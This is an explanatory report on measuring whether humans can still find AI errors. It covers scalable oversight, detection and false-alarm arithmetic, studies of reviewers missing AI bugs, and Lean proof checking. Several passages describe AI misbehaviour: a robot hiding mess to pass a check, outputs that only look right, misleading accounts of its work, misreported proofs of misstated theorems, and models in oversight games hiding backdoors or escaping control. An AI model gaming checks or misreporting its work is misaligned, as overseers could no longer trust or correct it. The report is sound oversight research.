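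In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) expect that at some point an AGI will be so intelligent that people cannot tell whether it is acting in their interest. They treat this as something that happens once AGI exists, not as what makes a system AGI.

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a site that explains ideas about AI safety, gives the most formal version. It defines an agent as "efficient" relative to you if the agent never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The definition is modeled on the stock market, where prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. If you could predict that an efficient agent's estimates would be 10 percent too high, the agent could have made the same correction itself. According to the entry, an agent efficient relative to all of humanity in every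 domain would almost surely be superintelligent.

Such an agent should also pass the error-finding threshold, because it could already have used any checking method that people know. The reverse does not follow, because a reviewer with an hour may find no errors in a report where a team with a month would find many.

### From too little time to too little ability

Research on "scalable oversight" deals with the same problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, introduced the term, and its main example is a robot that cleans offices. A user could judge the robot's work well by inspecting an office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The developers have to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot could pass that one by hiding the mess under a rug.

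In that example, people know how to check the work, but checking it every time is impractical. Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) referred to tasks that are too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

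We learn much about an AI from people missing its errors only if they lacked the ability to find them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable, and treats the difficulty of judging superhuman systems separately. A tester who gives overseers too little time will measure the effect of that limit instead of the AI's capability.

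### How much a flag is worth

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and an overseer flags 60 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the right ones. The overseer flags 12 wrong outputs and 49 right ones, so only 12 of the 61 flags are correct. If a new version of the system gets only 2 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the overseer's rates stay the same, the overseer flags about 1 wrong output and 50 right ones, so only about 1 in 51 flags is correct.

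| Per 1,000 outputs | 2 percent wrong | 0.2 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 2 |
| Errors the overseer flags | 12 | 1.2 on average |
| False alarms | 49 | 49.9 on average |
| Flags that are correct | About 1 in 5 | About 1 in 43 |
| Errors the overseer misses | 8 | 0.8 on average |

The overseer of the new version can still tell wrong outputs from right ones, since wrong outputs still get flagged at 12 times the rate of right ones. But whoever follows up the flags will now investigate about 42 false alarms for every real error, and the employer may decide that checking is no longer worth the cost.

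The overseer would probably also get worse at finding errors. Human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), so verifying AI output can become more expensive as the output becomes more accurate. If the detection rate fell to 30 percent, only about one flag in 84 would be correct. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who concluded that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI improves.

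Whether checking improves the result depends on what the overseer does after flagging an output. Suppose the overseer rewrites every flagged output, fixing all the real errors but spoiling one in ten of the outputs that were already right. With the old system, this fixes 12 errors and introduces about 5. With the new one, it fixes about 1 and still introduces about 5, so checking makes the work worse.

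More generally, checking reduces the number of errors only if

w × d > (1 − w) × f × s

where w is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and s is the share of falsely flagged outputs that the overseer spoils. For this overseer, checking stops helping once fewer than about 0.8 percent of the outputs are wrong. A system can therefore reach the point where checking no longer improves the result just by making fewer errors, even if each error is as easy to find as ever. The employer could move that point by having a second person approve each correction, which would lower s.

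### What it means when nobody finds an error

The number of errors an overseer should expect to find is the number present multiplied by the detection rate, so finding few or none can mean that the system makes few errors or that the overseer misses most of them. If the overseer used to find 12 errors per 1,000 outputs and now finds about one, the system may be making a tenth as many errors, or the overseer may be catching a tenth as large a share of them. Two errors with a detection rate of 60 percent and 20 errors with a detection rate of 6 percent both give an average of 1.2 errors found.

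*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people checking an AI agent's code were often highly confident while missing defects, so overseers' confidence doesn't establish whether they can still find errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears down the critical thinking and expert knowledge that oversight requires. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in a 1983 paper called it an irony of automation that operators lose practice as machines take over more of the work. A model could therefore reach the threshold for AGI without changing, because the people checking it had lost skill.

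To find out which explanation is right, a tester can plant known errors among the outputs. But the planted errors have to resemble the system's own, and a tester who cannot recognise a subtle flaw in a legal argument will have trouble planting one.

Using the system's natural errors avoids that problem but requires far more outputs. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, a tester needs about 25,000 outputs to get 50 errors, and someone has to be able to identify those errors. Burns and colleagues ran their experiments on tasks with known answers, and acknowledged that no such answers will be available for tasks that only superhuman models can solve and people cannot evaluate.

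Two overseers working separately can estimate the number of errors without a complete answer key. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second overseer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that the 10 errors on the second list are about half of a total of 20. If both overseers tend to miss the same things, the estimate will be too low. It also leaves out errors that neither could ever find, which matter most for this definition.

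No experiment can show that the detection rate and the false alarm rate are exactly equal. An overseer who catches 3 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 6 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent, so the tester has to decide beforehand how small a difference between the two rates to treat as zero.

### A chess engine and a careless assistant

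Most people cannot follow the reasons for a strong chess engine's moves. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should expect to recognise no mistakes in the engine's play, although a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. The engine has therefore passed the threshold for ordinary players, but it can only play chess. The definition would count it as AGI unless it also required a system to handle many kinds of task.

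A system that does nearly every office job better than the typical professional but often puts the wrong year on letters might qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter or on Google DeepMind's scale. It would not qualify if AGI means that people can no longer find the system's errors, because anyone can spot a wrong year.

Human experts would also fail to meet this definition, since colleagues regularly find mistakes in the work of good doctors and programmers. It therefore sets a higher standard than human-level ability, which is why OpenAI and Arbital connected the idea with superintelligence.

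Fixing the assistant's careless mistakes could push it over the threshold. Suppose it makes 100 errors, of which 90 are wrong dates and 10 are subtle misreadings of the law. An overseer who catches all the wrong dates and none of the misreadings has a detection rate of 90 percent. If the developer fixes the dates, the detection rate falls to zero, although the overseer is no worse and the misreadings have not changed. A tester should measure the detection rate separately for each type of error, because the overall rate can be high even when nobody catches errors of a particular type.

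People also fail to oversee some very simple systems effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that people struggle to oversee government algorithms, and that making an algorithm more transparent can make people less able to notice its mistakes. Those algorithms are nowhere near AGI. A program that made random claims about life on distant planets would be even harder to check, because nobody knows the answers.

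The definition could also require high accuracy. That would rule out the random program in principle, but testers can't measure accuracy on tasks whose answers they don't know. They could require high scores on tasks with known answers and assume that the ability carries over to the others, but that would make the definition partly a test of ability.

### When another AI helps with the checking

Overseers can use other AI systems as tools, which makes it harder to say whether a person has found the error. If an AI checker flags a missing clause in a contract and a lawyer looks and agrees, the lawyer has confirmed the error. But if the checker only labels the contract unsafe and the lawyer cannot tell why, the lawyer is repeating the checker's output.

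Comparing the accuracy of a person and an AI checker working as a team with that of the AI alone can show whether the person contributes anything. A person can be less accurate than the AI and still help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people were worse fact-checkers than an AI overall but raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent when they handled the cases it was unsure about. If the team did no better than the AI alone, the person would no longer be improving the result, however many errors the team caught.

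The checker doesn't have to be more capable than the system it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a checker of the same size from a different model family was as effective as a much stronger one. The stronger checker was more effective on open-ended factual questions.

A second checker helps more when it misses different errors from the first. The overseer who misses 8 of 20 errors might be given an AI checker that misses 6 of the 20. If their misses are unrelated, about 2.4 errors will get past both. If the checker misses only errors that the overseer also misses, all 6 will. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) says that almost nobody tests whether an AI checker and the model it checks fail in different ways. It adds that using models from different families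 makes their errors less correlated but does not remove their shared blind spot.

*Flow-by-Flow* raises the further difficulty that somebody has to verify what the AI checker did if a person remains accountable for the work. Using another AI for this only creates another output to verify, so a human reviewer with limited time has to do the final check.

### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

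For some tasks, finding an answer is extremely hard but checking it is easy. Nobody has a practical general method for finding the two large primes whose product is a given 600-digit number, but a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them. Similarly, a proof checker such as Lean can check mathematical proofs written in formal code.

If AGI is the point where people can no longer find a system's errors, solving famous mathematical problems with computer-checked proofs brings a system no closer to it. However capable the system became at tasks with checkable answers, people with ordinary tools could still find its errors. This is a serious fault in a measure of intelligence, but it makes sense for a measure of oversight, since nobody has to trust the system to accept the answer.

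Many tasks fall in between. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that experts who cannot give the right answer can often say which answers are definitely wrong. A heart specialist, for example, might not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but could rule out heart disease. Suppose a diagnostic system chooses from four options, its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, and the specialist can rule out one of those. The specialist will then catch a third of the mistakes with no false alarms.

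### The case for defining AGI this way

The best argument for the definition is that it marks the point where human checking stops working as a safety practice, which an ability score cannot do. Suppose two systems each get 980 of 1,000 answers right, and so score the same on an ordinary benchmark. The first system's errors are obvious, and an overseer catches 95 percent of them. The overseer catches only 5 percent of the second system's errors, which is no better than the rate at which they wrongly flag correct answers. After checking, one error remains in the first system's work and 19 remain in the second's.

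*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime it examines relies on. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains that under the EU's AI Act, for example, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to interpret the output correctly and be able to override it. An overseer who cannot tell good output from bad may still be able to override it but has no basis for deciding when.

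Training also relies on human judgement. Developers commonly reward a model for outputs that people rate highly, so if the raters cannot see an error, developers may reward an answer that only looks right.

A threshold is also more useful if crossing it gives somebody a reason to act. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers typically set capability thresholds to be "decision relevant", meaning they mark the level at which a model needs additional safeguards. The error-finding threshold meets that standard. A hospital that learned its doctors could no longer spot a system's prescribing errors would know that requiring a doctor's signature no longer protected patients from them.

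Oversight can fail well before people lose the ability to find errors. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that determine whether people can step in on time: how long an output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how closely operators watch the system, and whether they can correct the problem. An automated trading system, for example, might lose money through a mistake that anyone could recognise, before operators had time to stop it.

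Some oversight can also remain possible when people can no longer judge single outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish checking outputs one at a time from monitoring a system's behaviour over days or weeks. A bank might be unable to tell which loan refusals were mistaken, yet notice that its system refused one group of applicants far more often than another with the same repayment record.

Training may not break down at the threshold either. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly at GPT-2's level. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. It did much worse at learning to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train models to behave well. Burns and colleagues warn that the mistakes people make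 when supervising superhuman models may differ from those a small model makes.

A commenter on Arbital objected that when AI becomes smarter than people in every way, it becomes harder for people to do anything useful, but the safety problem remains the same in kind. This is a good reason not to wait for a single threshold that covers all cognitive work. Without deciding whether the system was AGI, the hospital could measure detection and false alarm rates for each task. It could then stop relying on doctors' review for prescriptions but keep it for discharge letters.

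## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Researchers can count the AI errors that people miss only if they know where all the errors are. They can find this out in several ways, each of which can distort the result.

### Ways to find out what people missed

Many researchers plant errors deliberately. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug, which gave the researchers an answer key. But people don't make the same mistakes as a model. The planted bugs were harder to find than the model's own known bugs, and more severe on average.

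The researchers also used real bugs from ChatGPT's answers, but these were too easy as a test because a reviewer had already noticed every one of them.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a different design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The researcher picks a task at which the AI is better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI without help from experts or their books, and experts then grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians judge how well they did.

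In sandwiching experiments, experts can catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. The design stops working once the AI knows more than every expert, because nobody can then mark the answers. Researchers have to hope that a method that helped non-experts oversee a weaker AI will also help experts oversee a stronger one.

People can check an AI's answers without an expert by waiting for the outcome. For example, a hospital could compare an AI's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. But this is slow, and patients may come to harm in the meantime. Some errors also never have visible effects, and a patient can get worse for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

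A team can also log the errors it discovers during real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person and several AI agents ran at an X-ray facility. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the logged errors made by a group of agents called "cogs". These percentages do not measure how good the person was at finding errors, because another agent may have corrected an error before the person saw it. The log also leaves out errors that the whole team missed.

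### Early experiments with AI helpers

The first experiments with language models tested whether AI could help people find errors they would otherwise miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) asked people to write misleading summaries of stories and articles, each with a deliberate flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, with no time limit. They found the deliberate flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time when they could also read eight criticisms written by an AI model.

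To check whether reviewers had just accepted whatever the AI suggested, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge every criticism. These writers considered 71 percent of the criticisms valid when reviewers had AI help and 73 percent when they did not, so the AI helped reviewers find more real flaws with little change in the share of invalid ones. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

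McAleese and colleagues ran a similar experiment with code. Their human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but AI checkers caught far more of the planted bugs. The researchers thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The second was that reviewers sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs. They added that some people could surely do better than the AI.

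The AI checkers also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. When a person edited the AI's review, it contained fewer false complaints than reviews by the AI alone but more than reviews by people alone.

In another test, McAleese and colleagues had an AI checker review ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When the checker reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the checker's comments. In 24 percent of these cases, that person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without the comments, only 6 percent got a similarly poor rating. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the first group contained only answers the checker had flagged. It still suggests that people had approved many flawed answers.

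Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment, with published answer keys in place of experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. Another answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words but had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with an AI assistant that often made mistakes, and 100 without it.

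| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts, or for readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, partly because they learned when to distrust it. They generally believed its facts but not its arithmetic, and some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to see whether the AI contradicted itself. The researchers told them the right answer after every question, which made it easier to learn when the AI was unreliable. An overseer of a real system would rarely get that feedback.

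The researchers recruited only ten people and left out the best performer in each group. These two had scored 84 and 89 percent without help, well above the AI. Leaving them out makes sense because a sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the AI, but the results therefore apply only to such people.

The AI also made people more confident than they should have been. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent. When the researchers combined the answers of several people who had used the AI, the answers with the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, were right only 81 percent of the time.

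A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. There are exceptions, such as the teams in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. A team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person would alone.

### Defects that pass the automatic checks

The most detailed recent experiment is in *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026. Its 36 participants, who could all program in Python, completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that an automatic check caught, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the check missed. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

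Participants readily noticed the code that failed the check. But they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 percent.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example that came with the task might not reveal this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

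The researchers traced what participants did in each attempt, which makes it possible to see where the failures occurred.

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
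| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People noticed the defect in 32 attempts, or 45 percent, slightly more often than they fixed it. In 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested anything specific to the task. Someone had the evidence on the screen and failed to understand it only five times. Most of the failures are therefore weak evidence that the defects were too hard for people to find.

But knowing what to test also takes skill. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

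The rate also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest. Using only one of these tasks, the researchers could have concluded that people catch most silent defects or hardly any.

Participants who missed a defect usually did not realize it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 3.5 when they had not.

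An employer monitoring the reviewers could not easily have spotted the careless ones. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successful attempts from failures, and eye movements did not do so reliably. Successful participants spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for unsuccessful participants, possibly because they were reading and thinking.

They also took longer, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defects they found, so the difference doesn't by itself show that people would catch more defects if they spent longer checking.

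### Why people trust a system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency, a related problem, is monitoring a machine less closely after it has worked well for a while. In an August 2026 position paper that reports no experiment, Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make both problems worse. An agent may cause what they call "approval fatigue" by asking for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. People are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own.

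*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence of complacency. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. A single success may have made people relax, but those 11 attempts came from six people, so the result needs repeating.

In interviews the same researchers held beforehand, some people described this happening to them. One checked an AI's work until it seemed to be doing well, then stopped checking. Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

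Experienced professionals also take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. Many had at least seven years' experience. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, an assumption that can let silent defects go unnoticed. The developers had trouble reviewing code they had not written, and they worked under time pressure. The researchers concluded that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

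The interviews show that oversight involves more than reviewing finished work. Developers also restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. An experiment that counts only the errors people find afterwards leaves out those a developer prevents by giving clear instructions. However, interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

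Checking an AI agent's work less often can be sensible. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches half of all errors, and each missed error adds ten hours of work. Checking every output then saves time only if more than about 1 in 60 outputs is wrong. A developer can reasonably stop checking when the error rate is 1 in 200, but stopping when it is 1 in 20 means trusting the agent too much. However, a developer who misses most errors will also underestimate how common they are, and so may stop checking too early.

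Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train the next model on the approvals of tired overseers, it may learn to produce more bad work.

### How the display affects what people find

An agent's work can be hard to check just because of how the software presents it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse websites for its user.

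In the first experiment, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists every step it takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had guessed the price for a child because it could not find one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer.

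The researchers then tried three new displays and asked people whether the agent's answers were correct. People identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this by drawing attention to the steps.

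The differences are based on few judgements, since 39 percent was 9 out of 23 and 65 percent was 15 out of 23. Each display also came with different questions, which may explain some of the differences.

For the last study, the researchers combined what they had learned into a new display. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A designer who judged the display by users' speed and confidence would have considered it a clear success.

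The best display may depend on what people can contribute. In the X-ray experiments, the agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person often noticed that a result made no scientific sense, especially when looking at a graph. More graphs would probably have helped that person more than longer logs.

### When the AI is much more capable than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap in ability grows. They used AI models as the overseers, so boredom and office deadlines could not affect the results. They had models of different abilities play four games, each with one side trying to defeat oversight and the other trying to maintain it:

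- In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify a secret opponent.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, an overseer tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer's control.

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has a rating of G in a game and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

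P = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)]

An overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9 percent chance against one rated 400 points higher.

A model can be more capable in general without being better at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating and separate ratings for its skill on each side of each game. The general rating came from a public website where people compare chatbots. The researchers expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off when there was nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses.

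Researchers have also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. This makes the capability gap between each model and its overseer smaller, but every step has to succeed.

For a general gap of 400 points, the researchers estimated that oversight with the best number of steps would succeed 13.5 percent of the time in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code, 9.4 percent in Wargames and 51.7 percent in Debate. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

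The reasons differed from game to game. In Debate, more capable judges made better decisions, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a working fault, but those faults were no harder to detect. A growing gap in general ability therefore does not always make errors harder to see.

These percentages do not predict how well people would do. Nobody rated human overseers on the same scale, so it is unclear which AI models are 400 points ahead of a skilled programmer. Engels and colleagues also point out that the hidden faults were often obvious to people. The games were simplified, and the models were following instructions to defeat oversight, which may not resemble how a real system would fail.

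### Which failures say something about the AI

An overseer may miss errors because they lack skill, time or good tools, or because they trust the system too much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people achieve. A company may have people who could find the errors but decide that checking costs too much, or neglect to check. In that case the number of missed errors reflects the company more than its AI. But capacity also depends on the company, because it includes staff and monitoring tools as well as expertise.

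An experiment can separate the causes by giving reviewers the same 100 planted errors, mixed with correct outputs, under better and better conditions. The figures below are invented.

| Conditions | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewers with a normal deadline | 35 |
| The same, with no deadline | 45 |
| The same, after a warning that some outputs are wrong | 58 |
| The same, with a better display | 70 |
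| Experts in place of ordinary reviewers | 90 |

In this example, reviewers with enough time, a warning and a better display find 35 of the 65 errors that people first missed. Finding another 20 takes an expert. Only the last 10 are evidence that people cannot find some errors, and somebody with better tools might still find those. The researcher would have to use different reviewers for each condition, since people would remember the errors. The researcher would also have to count false alarms, because a warning might make people flag everything.

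The size of each improvement also depends on the order of the changes. Extra time does little for a reviewer who doesn't know what to test, but it may help an expert a great deal. The table therefore doesn't show that a lack of time causes exactly 10 of the missed errors.

The **time** people have to check an AI's work depends mostly on their workplace. In Bowman and colleagues' test, people scored 49 percent on questions about stories with five minutes per question, while the published estimate without a time limit was 94 percent. The deadline caused the low score, not any limit on what people could understand. But the time people need also depends on the AI. If an agent did a month's worth of work every hour, no realistic number of reviewers could check it all, even if each error was easy to see.

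The developer or the employer is usually responsible for poor tools. These tools can make a system look harder to oversee than it is, and a better display would reveal this. The AI is partly responsible if it gives a misleading account of what it did, because a display based on that account will also mislead people.

How much reviewers over-trust an AI depends on both the AI and the workplace. An employer can rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and plant occasional errors to keep them alert. But reviewers relax partly because the system is usually right, and its fluent writing can make a wrong answer seem reliable.

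Of the reasons reviewers miss errors, **lack of skill** is the most informative about the AI, as long as the reviewers are good. If the best programmers in the world miss a defect despite having plenty of time and good tools, the AI has made an error that people can't find, at least for now. When beginners miss a defect that advanced programmers find, the problem is the employer's choice of reviewers.

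None of these experiments shows leading experts failing under such good conditions. McAleese and colleagues came fairly close by giving experienced programmers almost an hour for each short piece of code, but those programmers sometimes lacked the specialised knowledge they needed. The advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed about four in ten silent defects, but their tasks were short and they had little reason to take them seriously. One participant said they would have checked more carefully had the stakes been higher.

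The age of the AI models is another limitation. Bowman and colleagues used a model from 2022, McAleese and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-4o to test the three displays. The errors of the best models in December 2026 are probably rarer and harder to find. A new experiment would need natural errors from one of those models, reviewers who are among the best in their field, and someone who knows the subject even better than the reviewers do.

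## Checking mathematical proofs written by AI

In 2026, AI systems produced many mathematical proofs that very few people could check by reading. A research proof can be dozens of pages long and depend on earlier results that only a few specialists know well. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

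Mathematicians had a version of this problem before AI, because nobody can personally verify every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Most professions lack a remedy for it, but mathematicians can use a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in formal code.

### How Lean checks a proof

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which came out in 2013. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to use Lean is its library, Mathlib. Mathlib contains a large amount of mathematics that Lean has already verified, so a new proof can build on it.

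The user writes the theorem's statement and then its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. For example, suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n), which is even. The kernel needs a definition of "even" and a proof of the rule that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). If the proof had 2(m − n) at that step, the kernel would reject it.

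In *Lecture 14*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider Lean a natural fit for AI because only Lean's kernel has to be trustworthy, not whoever wrote the proof. The check is just as good even if a model finds the proof by wild guessing. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof contains, only that it exists.

Lean's kernel can have bugs, and AI agents have found some. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes four additional kernels that users can now run on the same proof, so a bug in one is less likely to let a false proof through. Lean also allows an author to skip a step by writing "sorry", or to add a new axiom. Anyone relying on a proof should confirm that it contains no "sorry" and no added axioms.

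### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's formal version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false.

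Lean will never accept a proof of that statement, but it would accept a proof that the statement is false. Someone could then announce that AI had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem and that Lean had checked the proof. The proof would be valid, but it would disprove a different statement from Fermat's Last Theorem.

Most people would be suspicious of that announcement, because Fermat's Last Theorem is famous and true. A mistake that makes a hard problem easy to prove is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Here are two attempts to state it:

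- For every number N, there is a number p such that p is greater than N **and** both p and p + 2 are prime.
- For every number N, there is a number p such that **if** p is greater than N, **then** both p and p + 2 are prime.

The first statement is the conjecture. The second can be proved in one line by always choosing p = 3. Since 3 and 5 are both prime, the "if … then" sentence is true for every N. In Lean the two versions differ by a single symbol, and an AI that had proved the second might report that it had proved the conjecture.

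### Statements that are thousands of lines long

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main Lean files skip no steps and add no axioms, but that a person still has to read each formal statement to see whether it matches the conjecture. If it doesn't match, Lean gives no error message, because the file still contains a valid proof of a different theorem. Someone who knows Lean could spot the mismatch quickly by reading the statement.

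Reading a statement takes much longer when it depends on definitions that Mathlib does not have yet. Buzzard reports that formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of new code.

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the crucial definitions, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

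Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes some sense, because if the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. However, a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

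The check can also be hard to run. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

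About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI wrote in its notes that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

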